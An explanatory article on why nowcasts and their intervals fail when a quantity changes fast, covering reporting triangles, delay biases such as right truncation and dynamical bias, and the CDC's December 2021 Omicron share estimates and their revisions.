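# Nowcasting error when the measured quantity is changing fast

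## What a nowcast is and what its interval promises

A nowcast is an estimate of the present or very recent value of a quantity, made before the data for that date are complete. Economists nowcast the current quarter's output, epidemiologists estimate how many people fell ill this week, and insurers estimate accidents that customers have not yet reported. Published nowcasts usually include an interval, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. An old figure is nearly as good as a new one when the quantity is changing slowly, but when it is changing fast, the old figure and any interval computed from it can be badly wrong.

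At the peak of Sweden's first COVID-19 wave in spring 2020, daily deaths seemed to level out at around 60. More than two weeks later, once the late reports were in, the number was close to 120. Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin (2020), in *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay*, suggest a reason for such underestimates. The Swedish Public Health Agency knew about the delays and ended its trend line ten days before the latest date, but its bar chart still showed the days with incomplete counts, which looked like a decline.

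### Dates, vintages and revisions

The target quantity of an estimate is exactly what is being estimated, including the population and the date. "COVID-19 hospitalisations in Germany" is too vague to be one. In November 2021, German governments tied restrictions to a much narrower figure, which *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. It is the number of people per 100,000 inhabitants whose positive test a local health authority registered during a given seven days and who went into hospital, that week or later. Someone whose test was registered on 1 December and who entered hospital on 12 December counts towards 1 December.

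That day is the reference date, when the measured event happened or the measured state held. The report date is when the observation became available to the estimator, and the reporting delay is the time between the two. In the German figure, the delay includes a period of illness as well as paperwork, so faster paperwork could not have removed all of it.

Nowcasts can use the same data but estimate different quantities. Laboratories sequence a small sample of positive tests, reading the virus's genome to find out which variant each patient had. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (MacArthur, Robacker and colleagues, 2026) describes the US SARS-CoV-2 Variant Nowcast Hub, a platform to which research teams submit weekly estimates. Teams estimate each variant's share of all infections in a state, which nobody can observe directly.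 This share can differ from the variant's share of the sequenced samples, so a team could predict the sequenced share perfectly and still be wrong about infections.

A vintage is a dataset or an estimate as it stood on a given day, and a revision is the change from one vintage to the next. The table tracks an invented count that eventually reaches 1,000, for a reference date of 1 March. The shares on day 0 and day 14 match what Wolffram and colleagues found for German hospitalisations (50–60% on the same day, around 85% after two weeks), and the other rows are interpolated.

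| Vintage | Days after the reference date | Count for 1 March so far | Share of eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | 550 | 55% |
| 8 March | 7 | 760 | 76% |
| 15 March | 14 | 850 | 85% |
| 22 March | 21 | 890 | 89% |
| 29 March | 28 | 920 | 92% |

In the 29 March vintage, the count for 1 March is 92% complete, but the count for 29 March is only 55% complete. A chart of the whole month from that vintage therefore shows a fall of 40% between those dates, even if the true count was the same on both days.

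Percentages change between vintages too. Epidata API's *Understanding and accessing versioned data* tracks an estimate of the percentage of outpatient doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020 that were related to COVID-19. The estimate was about 2.3% in the 7 May vintage and later rose to almost 6%. New classifications can also cause revisions. In April 2025, virologists split one branch of the SARS-CoV-2 family tree in two, which changed the labels of some samples without any new data.

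The "true" value used to judge a nowcast is therefore also a vintage, and someone has to choose it. Wolffram and colleagues chose the data of 8 August 2022 in advance, assuming the numbers would be stable by then. They were not quite stable, since the German figures for a given reference date still rose by more than 3% after 70 days. The choice also meant that late additions had 259 days to arrive for the first day of the study but only 100 for the last. In retrospect, the team thought it might have been better to count only the reports that arrived within a fixed number of days of each reference date.

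### Nowcast, forecast and hindcast

A nowcast concerns today, or a day so recent that its data are still coming in, while a forecast concerns a future date and a hindcast a past one. Wilsens, Antonio and Claeskens (2025) explain in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* that the events in a nowcast, unlike those in a forecast, have already happened or are happening now, and are unknown only because of a delay in observing or reporting them.

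Public-health bodies do not keep to this usage. The Variant Nowcast Hub collects estimates for every day from 31 days before the nowcast date to 10 days after it, and calls the whole span a nowcast. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) contrasts "empiric estimates" with "Nowcast estimates (model-based projections)" on its page *Variants and Genomic Surveillance*. But Bakis, Magee and Olesen (2026), of the CDC's forecasting centre, call the same exercise "forecasting" in *Retrospective evaluation of variant forecasting models*, because the dates fall after the last available data, even if they are not in the future. They add that other writers on infectious disease reserve "nowcasting" for methods that explicitly allow for incomplete counts.

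The dispute over terms obscures a difference in method. When part of a day's count has arrived, the estimator can scale it up. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, give the simplest case: if 4 cases are in, and past experience suggests that 40% of cases arrive this early, the expected total is 4 / 0.40 = 10. For variant shares, there is often no partial count to scale, because sequences are rarely available for the last week or two before the nowcast date, as MacArthur and colleagues note. An estimate for today then has to extend a curve fitted to older data, which makes it a forecast of the present, with a forecast's weaknesses.

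Vintages also matter when researchers test a method on past data. Bakis and colleagues point out that a model re-run for a past date must use only the data available on that date. Filtering by reference date (their "event date") is an easy mistake, because it lets in samples taken before the cut-off but reported after it.

### From insurance claims to epidemics

Statistical methods for incomplete counts came out of insurance. An insurer has to hold reserves for accidents that have happened but that customers have not yet reported, which actuaries call "incurred but not reported" claims. The actuarial paper *Predicting IBNYR Events and Delays, Part I Continuous Time* describes the general problem, in which events occur at an unknown rate and each is reported after a random delay whose distribution is also unknown. Actuaries arrange the counts in a table with a row for each period of occurrence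 and a column for each length of delay. The more recent the row, the fewer of its counts are known, so the known counts form a triangle. The chain ladder, probably the most widely used method, estimates the pattern of delays from the older rows and uses it to fill in the recent ones. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (Verbelen, Antonio and colleagues, 2019) shows that the actuaries' "run-off triangle" is the same as the epidemiologists' "reporting triangle".

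Ecologists reached a similar idea when estimating animal populations. If trappers keep every animal they catch, the daily catch falls, and how fast it falls indicates how many animals there were at the start. This "removal method" dates back to at least the 1930s. Altmejd and colleagues applied it to Sweden, treating the deaths on a given day as the animals and each day's new reports of those deaths as the catch.

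AIDS brought the problem to public health. Harris (1987), in *Delay in Reporting Acquired Immune Deficiency Syndrome (AIDS)*, compared the official count of 33,350 US cases at the end of March 1987 with an estimated 42,670 that physicians had diagnosed by then, which means the count was missing more than a fifth of them. About 70% of cases took two months or more to reach the authorities, and about 5% took more than three years. Harris also found that the median delay had grown by 0.6 months since mid-1986, so a correction based on older delays would have been too small. *The analysis of delays in disease reporting* (1990) treated the same AIDS data as right truncated, meaning that they lacked events that had happened but had not yet been reported. It found the shortest delays in the Northeast and the longest in the South.

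The word "nowcasting", a contraction of "now" and "forecasting", comes from meteorology, where it usually means estimating the weather over a very short period, historically by extrapolating radar images. Economists use it for a different problem. As *Nowcasting with Daily Data* (Modugno, Reichlin and colleagues, 2012) points out, weather forecasters know today's weather, whereas economists have to forecast the present and even the recent past. The first official figure for US gross domestic product appears about a month after the quarter ends, and in the euro area it takes two to three weeks longer. *Now-casting and the real-time data flow* (Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues, 2013) traces the modern models to a project that began at the US Federal Reserve in 2003. These models use related series that come out earlier, such as business surveys and industrial production, since they have no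 partial count to complete.

Epidemiologists used nowcasts during the 2009 influenza pandemic and a 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, then on a far larger scale for COVID-19. A German COVID-19 study compared eight nowcasting methods in real time, every day from November 2021 to April 2022. The US Variant Nowcast Hub received its first submissions in October 2024.

### What the interval promises

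Suppose a laboratory sequences 1,000 samples drawn at random from all infections on one day, and 300 belong to a new variant. The estimated share is 30%. Another random 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure, because each sample includes only some of the infections. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this sampling error, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 27.2% to 32.8%. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many laboratories drew samples and computed intervals this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share.

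A prediction interval is a range for a value that nobody has observed yet, such as the variant's share among the *next* 100 samples from the same day. That share varies by chance even if the true proportion is exactly 30%, so the interval has to cover this variation as well as the uncertainty about the true proportion. It runs from about 21% to 39%, more than three times as wide as the interval for the true proportion alone. Readers who confuse the two intervals will misjudge what counts as a miss.

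Coverage is the fraction of issued intervals that contain the value later established. The stated rate is the nominal coverage, and the observed rate is the empirical coverage. A forecaster whose 95% intervals contain the established value 70% of the time is overconfident.

One miss does not show that a method's intervals are unreliable. A well-calibrated 95% interval misses one time in twenty on average, and among twenty independent ones the chance of at least one miss is 64%. Three or more misses would happen about one time in 13. Five or more would happen only about one time in 400, so that many would be real evidence of poor calibration. The CDC's famous miss on the Omicron variant's share in December 2021 therefore does not, by itself, establish how good the method's intervals usually were. The size of a miss also matters, since a well-calibrated interval should almost never miss by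 several times its own width. Twenty consecutive daily nowcasts are not twenty independent tests, because they share most of their data and one bad assumption can make them all miss.

### Speed times delay

The growth rate r is the proportional change per unit of time. A count with a steady growth rate r grows by a factor of e^(rt) in time t, and its doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r. At 10% a day, a count doubles in about seven days.

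A share cannot grow like this for long, because it cannot exceed 100%. Statisticians therefore often work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a share p, which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and is zero at 50%. If a variant outgrows its competitors by a constant margin, its log-odds rise in a straight line. With a slope of 0.1 a day, the variant takes 24 days to go from 1% to 10%, another 22 to reach 50% and another 22 to reach 90%. The share itself rises slowly, then very fast, then slowly again, because its daily change is the slope times p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%.

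Now let the newest usable data be d days old. Somebody who reads the old value as the current one makes an error of roughly

error ≈ speed of change × delay.

A variant is at 50% in a random sample of 1,000, with a sampling error of about ±3.1 points, and the data are ten days old. In a slow month, its log-odds rise by 0.01 a day, which adds about a quarter of a point to its share each day. After ten days the estimate is 2.5 points too low, which is less than the sampling error, and few people would notice. In a fast month, the log-odds rise by 0.1 a day. At the initial daily rate, the share would rise 25 points in ten days, but it actually rises 23 because growth slows as the share moves above 50%. The published interval is still ±3.1 points. Sequencing ten times as many samples would narrow it to about ±1 point but wouldn't reduce the 23-point error.

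For counts, the proportional error is about r × d, the growth rate times the delay. Harris put the doubling time of the US AIDS epidemic at about 6 months in 1982 and 15–16 months in 1986. A figure two months old would have needed to be raised by 26% in 1982 and by 9% in 1986. The same calculation applies to an AI system's time horizon if the best systems improve between the test and the publication of its result. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the system is predicted to succeed at a given rate.

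A nowcast is meant to remove this error by estimating the speed and carrying the old value forward. The remaining error is the error in the estimated speed multiplied by the delay. If the estimated slope in log-odds is wrong by 0.03 a day, a ten-day projection from 50% ends up about 7 points off, still more than twice the sampling error.

Besides sampling error, nowcasts have three sources of error that their intervals usually omit, wholly or in part. Delay leaves the newest events out of the data, and any correction for it depends on a guess about how many are still to be reported. Selection bias arises when the chance of being measured depends on the thing measured. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of cases with a recorded date of first symptoms fell from over 90% to around 50% as the outbreak grew and health teams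 made their questionnaires optional, which made the curve look flatter than it was. Misspecification is a mismatch between the model's assumptions and the process that produced the data, and it can develop within days. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (first version 2019) reports that the proportion of COVID-19 deaths that reached the English statistics within two days rose from around 50% to around 70% in two weeks. A model that still assumed 50% would have estimated 140 deaths from 70 early reports, when the true number would have been 100.

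## How reporting delay distorts the picture during growth

To correct a recent count for reporting delay, analysts need to know what fraction of that date's events has already been reported. They usually estimate this from how long past reports took. During growth, however, recent events outnumber older ones, and the data include only the recent events that were reported quickly. Delays therefore look shorter than they are, recent counts look more complete than they are, and the correction is too small.

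### The reporting triangle and the chain ladder

The reporting triangle below is invented. It gives the cumulative number of reports for each week's events, as known at the end of week 5. In this example, every report arrives within three weeks.

| Week of event | Same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 225 | 270 | 300 |
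| 3 | 220 | 330 | 396 | – |
| 4 | 330 | 495 | – | – |
| 5 | 500 | – | – | – |

Somebody who plots the latest figure in each row gets 200, 300, 396, 495 and 500, and growth seems to have stopped.

The chain ladder estimates the missing counts by comparing columns. The combined count for weeks 1 to 4 grew from 800 in the week of the event to 1,200 a week later, a factor of 1.5. Over the following week, the combined count for weeks 1 to 3 grew from 705 to 846, a factor of 1.2. In the last step, the combined count for weeks 1 and 2 grew from 450 to 500, a factor of 1.11. The three factors multiply to 2, so a week's first count is half of its final count.

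Let F(k) be the fraction of events reported within k weeks, with F(0) = 50%, F(1) = 75% and F(2) = 90%. Dividing each week's latest count by the fraction reported so far gives 440 events in week 3, 660 in week 4 and 1,000 in week 5. Events have in fact been rising by about half every week, including the last.

The method divides by F(k), so an error in F(k) causes an error in the estimate. If 60% of events are reported in the same week instead of 50%, 500 reports imply 833 events instead of 1,000. The same error in F(k) changes the estimate more when F(k) is low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) multiplies the latest month's count by up to five, which implies that as few as 20% of incidents have been reported. The multiplier would be 6.7 if that share were 15%, and 4 if it were 25%.

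### Forward and backward delays

The chain ladder compares counts only within the same event week, so growth does not bias it as long as the delays stay the same. An analyst who instead pools the delays of all 1,891 reports received so far will underestimate the typical delay, because the slow reports from weeks 3, 4 and 5 are not in the data yet. This bias is called right truncation bias. Of the pooled reports, 1,300 arrived in the week of the event, so F(0) appears to be 69%, and the estimate for week 5 is 727 instead of 1,000. The mean delay appears to be 0.44 weeks when it is really 0.85.

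Another analyst might take only the reports that arrived during week 5 and trace each back to the week of its event. Of these 761 reports, 500 are for events in week 5, 165 for week 4, 66 for week 3 and 30 for week 2. No reports are missing from this group, but its mean delay is still only 0.51 weeks, because week 5 had far more events than week 2 and so contributed more reports, all with short delays. Epidemiologists call this dynamical bias. *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases* (Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues, 2024) compares it to a growing population, which has more young people than its death rates alone would produce.

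The two analysts have grouped the same kind of data differently. Forward delays are measured from events that share a reference date to their reports, along a row of the triangle. Backward delays are measured from reports that share a report date back to their events, along a diagonal. Any single case has the same delay in either direction, but the distributions differ whenever the number of events is changing. A nowcast needs the forward distribution, because F(k) is the fraction of one date's events reported within k days or weeks.

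Truncation also differs from censoring, in which the analyst knows about a case but is still waiting for its outcome. A patient still in hospital after six days has a stay of at least six days, and standard survival methods can use that information. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, warn that leaving such cases out of an analysis makes the delay look too short, just as truncation does.

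### How much growth shortens the observed delay

Let f(τ) be the distribution of forward delays and b(τ) the distribution of backward delays. A report that arrives today after a delay of τ days belongs to an event τ days ago. If events grow at rate r, there were only e^(−rτ) times as many events on that day as there are today. The number of today's reports with delay τ is therefore proportional to e^(−rτ)f(τ), and dividing by the total over all delays gives

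b(τ) = e^(−rτ) f(τ) / ∫ e^(−rx) f(x) dx.

Suppose the forward delay is exponential with a mean of 10 days, so that f(τ) = 0.1e^(−0.1τ). If events grow at a rate of 0.1 a day, the density of observed delays is proportional to e^(−0.2τ), which is exponential with a mean of 5 days, half the true mean. If events instead decline at a rate of 0.05 a day, the exponent becomes −0.05τ and the observed mean is 20 days. For an exponential delay with mean μ and a growth rate r, the observed mean is μ / (1 + rμ).

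This bias comes from variation in the delays. If every report took exactly 10 days, the observed mean would be 10 days at any growth rate, because there would be no short delays to over-represent.

### Deaths per case

Growth also biases ratios between an early event and a later one, such as deaths per case. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, give the general formula. Suppose a fraction p of cases die, after a delay with distribution h(s). When cases grow steadily at rate r, the ratio of deaths to cases settles at

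p ∫ e^(−rs) h(s) ds,

which is p / (1 + rμ) for an exponential delay with mean μ.

If a disease kills 2% of patients after 10 days on average, daily deaths divided by daily cases will be only 1% while cases grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, because most of today's deaths are among the smaller number of people who fell ill earlier. In a long decline at 0.05 per day, the same ratio settles at 4%. The disease would seem to have become four times as deadly, although nothing about it had changed. Total deaths divided by total cases does not overshoot in this way, and equals 2% once the epidemic is over and every death has been counted.

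A fixed delay does not help during the growth phase. If every death came exactly 10 days after the case, the ratio of deaths to cases would fall to e^(−1), or 37%, of its true value, which is worse than with an exponential delay of the same mean. An analyst who estimated this delay perfectly could still badly misjudge how deadly the disease is.

Britton and Scalia Tomba use an example based on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. With cases doubling every 20 days and death taking 9 days on average, deaths per case would underestimate the fatality rate by about 24%. A common remedy is to count only patients who have already died or recovered. But recovery took 17 days on average, so deaths are counted sooner than recoveries, and this estimate is too high during growth. The relative error is only about 5% if the true fatality rate is 70%, but with the same delays it would be about 20% if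 the true rate were 2%.

### How large the errors get

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, public-health bodies needed to know the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms, to set the length of quarantine. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, Overton, Stage and colleagues (2020) estimated it from 65 people who had travelled from Wuhan, using data up to 20 January 2020. Infections in Wuhan were then growing at an estimated rate of 0.25 per day, so most of the travellers had caught the virus recently, and those with long incubation periods had not yet fallen ill.

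Correcting for truncation raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The difference matters more for the longest incubation periods, where the correction raised the estimated time by which 99% of cases would show symptoms from 10 to 14 days. Under the corrected distribution, a 10-day quarantine would miss about 5% of cases instead of 1%.

Later data supported the correction. The corrected mean was 4.84 days for 162 travellers with a cut-off of 9 February, and also 4.84 days for a separate group of 52 people infected through known contacts outside Wuhan. These samples are small, but all three corrected figures are close together and well above 3.49 days.

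Park and colleagues tested the correction methods on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true delays. They used average delays of 3.6, 5.9 and 8.3 days and growth rates from −0.2 to 0.2 a day. Methods that ignored truncation underestimated the mean delay, and the error increased with both the growth rate and the delay. Charniga and colleagues report that the error could reach 50% in a fast-growing epidemic with long delays. The methods that performed poorly also gave intervals that were too narrow.

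A simple alternative is to estimate delays only from older events, because slow reports of recent events are still missing. In the simulations, this worked better than most of the other crude methods. But it leaves less data, and some of the bias remains if the cut-off is too recent.

### Why two corrections overshoot

Since right truncation and dynamical bias have different causes, it may seem prudent to correct for both. Some COVID-19 analyses tried to do so. But under steady exponential growth, the two biases are the same distortion reached by two routes. Pooling every report received so far gives the same distribution as taking only today's reports, provided that the growth has gone on for long enough. (The triangle's two means, 0.44 and 0.51 weeks, differ only because its history begins abruptly in week 1.)

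With the same 10-day exponential delay and growth of 0.05 a day, the observed mean is 6.7 days. Multiplying the observed distribution by e^(0.05τ) and rescaling it restores the mean to 10 days. Applying the correction twice gives 20 days. At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, the second correction cancels the exponential decay, and the estimated delay has no finite mean. A nowcast based on such an estimate would be much too high because it would greatly overestimate the number of events still to be reported.

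During a decline, truncation bias nearly disappears because few events are recent enough to be missing, but backward delays become too long. Charniga and colleagues recommend analysing forward delays and correcting only for truncation. This correction divides the probability of each delay by the probability that a report would have arrived by now, so it does not require an estimate of the growth rate. Correcting backward delays does require that estimate, which is often the reason for making the nowcast.

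### When the delays themselves change

All of these corrections assume that the forward delay stays the same. Week 5 of the triangle has 500 reports and an assumed completeness of 50%, which gives an estimated total of 1,000. If each event independently has a 50% chance of reaching the data in the same week, this estimate has a standard error of √(500 × 0.5) / 0.5, or about 32, and a 95% interval from about 938 to 1,062.

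If the surge has overloaded the reporting office and only 40% of events were reported in the week they occurred, the true total is 1,250. That is four times as far from the estimate of 1,000 as the edge of the interval is. A larger count would narrow the interval relative to the estimate, but the estimate would still be 20% too low.

An interval that allowed for any completeness between 40% and 60% would run from 833 to 1,250 before accounting for random variation, making it more than three times as wide as the original. Whether it is wide enough depends on how much reporting can change in a few weeks, which is hard to judge from a history of quiet weeks.

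When a surge slows reporting, the nowcast is usually too low while the numbers are climbing. Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian Process Nowcasting*, note that strain on hospitals and administrative staff can lengthen delays during epidemic peaks. In Sierra Leone's Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, the mean time from first symptoms to testing rose from around 5 days to around 7 as cases increased, then fell again. Park and colleagues suggest testing capacity as a possible reason. They found that truncation shortened the observed mean by only about half a day during the fastest growth, so the change in the delay was several times larger than the bias that the standard corrections remove.

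Suppose reporting delays are exponential and their mean rises from 5 days to 7. The share of cases reported within three days would fall from 45% to 35%. A nowcast that still used the 45% figure would underestimate the number of cases by 23%.

Delays can also shorten, for example when health authorities isolate patients sooner. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* (Park, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examines the time between one person's first symptoms and those of the person they infected, using COVID-19 data from China outside Hubei province. The paper found that pooling these intervals over the whole period had made earlier estimates of the initial reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects) too low by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

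Expert judgement does not reliably correct for delayed reports. Hawryluk and colleagues asked 36 epidemiologists to estimate Brazil's true daily COVID-19 deaths on two dates in 2020 from the incomplete data then available. The median guesses were fairly close, but only 36% of the experts' intervals contained the true value for 8 October, and 50% for 19 November, when the raw count was falling and the true count was rising.

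### What time-varying models can repair

The simplest way to allow for changing delays is to estimate F(k) only from a window of recent weeks. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* warns that a window that is too long averages away short-term changes in reporting. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer reports, and the slow reports for its newest weeks have not yet arrived.

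More flexible models let the delay vary from date to date. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* (Günther, Bender and colleagues, 2020) allows it to change over time and by day of the week. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes such a model based on the reporting hazard, which is the probability that a case not reported before a given delay is reported at that delay. In the triangle, the hazard is 50% in the week of the event, 50% one week later and 60% two weeks later. In the model, the hazard can depend on the length of the delay, the date the person fell ill and the report date.

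The report-date effect allows the model to detect a sudden slowdown. Suppose that in week 5 the overloaded office processes all outstanding cases at four-fifths of its usual rate. It then receives 132 new reports for week 4 instead of 165, and 53 for week 3 instead of 66. The model can infer the slowdown from these shortfalls and apply it to week 5, lowering the assumed completeness from 50% to 40% and raising the estimate from 1,000 to 1,250.

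But this works only if old and new cases slow down together. If the office clears its backlog first and lets new cases wait, reports for weeks 3 and 4 arrive on schedule. The 500 reports for week 5 then fit 1,000 events at 50% completeness and 1,250 events at 40% equally well. Until later reports arrive, no one can tell which is right from the triangle alone, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly delays and event counts can change.

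Even visible changes can be hard to distinguish from chance. The shortfall of 33 reports for week 4 is only about twice its standard error, and in a small region random variation would hide it. In *Detecting changes in generation and serial intervals under varying pathogen biology*, Pung, Russell and Kucharski (2024) simulated a related delay, the time between symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. With 100 pairs of patients, they detected a one-day difference between two variants only 29% to 54% of the time, depending on how quickly patients were isolated.

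Flexible models seem to improve nowcasts. In *Correcting delayed reporting of COVID‐19 using the generalized‐Dirichlet‐multinomial method*, Stoner, Halliday and Economou (2022) tested one on 15 months of English hospital deaths, repeatedly nowcasting as if in real time. It was consistently more accurate than the competing models. It models the number of deaths separately from the delays, and lets the fraction reported at each delay vary more than it would if deaths were reported independently of one another. Allowing for this extra variation helps correct the overly narrow interval in the week 5 example, at least to the extent that future disruptions resemble past ones.

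The model of Lison and colleagues also assumes a maximum delay and leaves out events reported later than that. It needs a rule for smoothing the counts as well. One common rule uses the latest level as the best guess for the next day, which tends to flatten a rising curve where reports are scarce. In simulated outbreaks with long delays, smoothing the case counts before estimating the reproduction number could bias both results, while estimating them together in one model avoided the problem.

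The final interval can also be too narrow if an analyst corrects the case counts and then treats them as known data in the next calculation, because this leaves out the uncertainty in the correction. To include it, Lison and colleagues repeated the second calculation on 50 plausible versions of the corrected counts, which took far more computing time. They note that some existing methods omit this uncertainty.

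## Projecting a growth curve across the weeks without data

The CDC has no partial count of the latest variant sequences to scale up, so it fits a growth curve to older sequences and extends it to the present. In December 2021, this method put Omicron at 73% of US infections in a week when its share was probably about 40%. Omicron was spreading so fast that a modest error in its estimated growth rate caused a very large error in its estimated share.

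### How the CDC's nowcast works

Lambrou, Shirk and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Surveillance for SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, describe the method as the CDC ran it between June 2021 and January 2022. The median time from taking a sample to having a usable sequence was 15 days. For older weeks, the CDC estimated each variant's share directly from the sequences, weighting each one by the number of infections it represented. For the latest two weeks, it used a multinomial logistic regression fitted to the most recent 21 weeks of data.

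In this model, each variant v has a starting level α and a constant growth rate δ. Its share at time t is

f_v(t) = exp(α_v + δ_v t) / Σ_u exp(α_u + δ_u t),

where the sum runs over all variants, so that the shares always add up to 100%. With only two variants, this becomes the familiar straight line in log-odds, whose slope is the difference between the two growth rates. The nowcast is the height of this line at today's date, converted back into a share. Its interval reflects uncertainty about the line's level and slope. The CDC also allows for the fact that sequences from the same laboratory may resemble one another, which a simple random-sampling formula would ignore.

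The 15 days is a median, so half of the sequences took longer. The CDC's *Interpretive Summary for December 17, 2021* (2021), a weekly bulletin published as Omicron was starting to spread rapidly, gave a median of about three weeks.

### Why the error grows with distance

A fitted line is most certain near the middle of its data. If the slope is slightly wrong, the line tilts around that point, and the error increases with every further day. Let t̄ be the average date of the data, with each date weighted by how much information it provides. The variance of the projected log-odds at date t is then

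variance(t) = variance of the level at t̄ + (t − t̄)² × variance of the slope.

The second term grows with the square of the distance. It is four times as large twenty days from the centre of the data as it is at ten days. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows roughly in proportion to the distance when the projection is far from the data.

Projecting the same number of days ahead produces a larger error when a variant grows quickly. Lambrou and colleagues estimated initial doubling times of 3.2 days for Omicron and 7.2 days for Delta, its predecessor. The table shows both variants projected 15 days ahead from a share of 1%, using the correct growth rate and rates 20% too low and 20% too high.

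| Variant | Doubling time | Rate 20% too low | Correct rate | Rate 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omicron | 3.2 days | 12% | 21% | 33% |
| Delta | 7.2 days | 3.1% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

The range is 21 percentage points wide for Omicron and 2.3 points wide for Delta. Over the 15 days, the log-odds rise by 3.25 for Omicron and 1.44 for Delta, so a 20% error amounts to 0.65 for Omicron and 0.29 for Delta. Omicron's share also ends up closer to 50%, where a given error in log-odds changes the share most.

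An error of 20% in the growth rate is easy to make. Suppose 10,000 sequences are available for each past week, and Omicron makes up 1% of the latest one. That week contains about 100 Omicron sequences, and the three weeks before it contain about 22, 5 and 1, going back in time. The other 17 weeks of the 21-week window contain practically none, so they contribute almost nothing to the estimate. With these counts, random sampling alone gives the growth rate a 95% interval of about ±19%.

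For the latest week with data, the model's 95% interval for Omicron's share would run from 0.8% to 1.2%. Fifteen days later, it would run from 11% to 35%, and uncertainty about the slope would account for 94% of the variance. Even these intervals assume that the sequences are a random sample and the growth rate is constant.

An error in the starting level also affects the projection. Popular Science's *Why it’s so hard to make quick, accurate estimates* points out that small changes in Omicron's assumed initial prevalence could greatly change a model's results. If the true share 15 days ago was 2% instead of 1%, the projection for today rises from 21% to 34%. In log-odds, this error stays nearly constant as the projection gets longer, while an error in the slope grows.

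### Omicron's share, vintage by vintage

The CDC published its first estimate of Omicron's share for the week ending 18 December 2021 on 20 December and revised it on 28 December. The successive estimates were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Week ending | By 17 December | 20–21 December | 28 December | Early January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December | 2.9% | about 13% | – | – |
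| 18 December | – | 73.2% (34.0–94.9) | 22.5% (15.4–31.5) | reportedly about 38% |
| 25 December | – | – | 58.6% (41.5–74.0) | 77% |
| 1 January | – | – | – | 95.4% (92.9–97) |

The CDC's first revision raised its estimate of Omicron's share for the week ending 11 December from 2.9% to about 13% after it analysed more samples, according to NPR's *Omicron is now the dominant COVID strain in the U.S* (2021). A week later, Fox News reported that the agency had cut its estimate for the week ending 18 December from 73.2% to 22.5%. Global News reported in January that the estimate for the week ending 25 December had risen from 58.6% to 77%.

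The 38% figure comes from The Epoch Times, whose report mixes up the dates of other revisions, so it is weak evidence by itself. But *Analysis of distribution characteristics of COVID-19 in America*, which used the CDC's tracking data, gives 40.64% for the same week. Lambrou and colleagues also report that Omicron first exceeded 50% in the week ending 25 December, which rules out 73% for the week before. The later value was therefore probably about 40%, roughly midway between the CDC's first two estimates.

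The 20–21 December estimate went wrong mainly because its slope was too steep. It showed Omicron rising from 13% to 73% in one week. That is an 18-fold increase in Omicron's odds (its share divided by the remainder), or a doubling every 1.7 days. Lambrou and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 3.2 days. Growth at that rate from the same 13% would have brought Omicron to about 40%, very close to the later figure.

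The 28 December vintage got the growth rate almost exactly right, as its rise from 22.5% to 58.6% implies that Omicron's odds doubled every 3.1 days. But the odds were too low by a factor of a little over two in both weeks, as if the whole curve had been shifted about four days later. The two low estimates probably share one cause, so they should not count as independent failures.

The first estimate, 73.2%, attracted the most criticism. Its interval reportedly ran from 34.0% to 94.9%, and the interval for the second estimate, 22.5%, ran from 15.4% to 31.5%. If those bounds are right, the later value of about 40% fell inside the first interval but outside the second, which was about a quarter as wide.

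The interval for the following week, 41.5% to 74.0%, also missed, though narrowly. The next vintage put the share at 77%. That figure was probably still a projection, because the CDC used the model for the latest two weeks, but it fits the other figures. Growth at the 3.2-day doubling time from 38–41% a week earlier gives 74–76%.

The first interval was only a limited success because it covered 61 percentage points and the later value was close to its lower end. One success is little evidence of how often such intervals contain the later value, and a hospital could not have used an interval this wide to determine whether most of its patients had Delta or Omicron. The width did correctly reflect how little anyone could infer from a few early sequences of a variant that was doubling every three days.

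Projecting gave the CDC a smaller error than reusing its earlier estimate would have. It had put Omicron at 0.4% for the week ending 4 December, and carrying that figure forward to the week ending 18 December would have given an estimate about 40 points too low. The nowcast of 73.2% was about 33 points too high, and on the log-odds scale it was much closer to the later value than 0.4% was.

### The CDC's explanation and its critics

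CDC spokesperson Jasmine Reed told Fox News that Omicron's rapid increase was partly responsible for the revision and that the earlier chart had included "a wide predictive interval." A spokesperson told Reuters that more data had come in for the week, with a lower proportion of Omicron.

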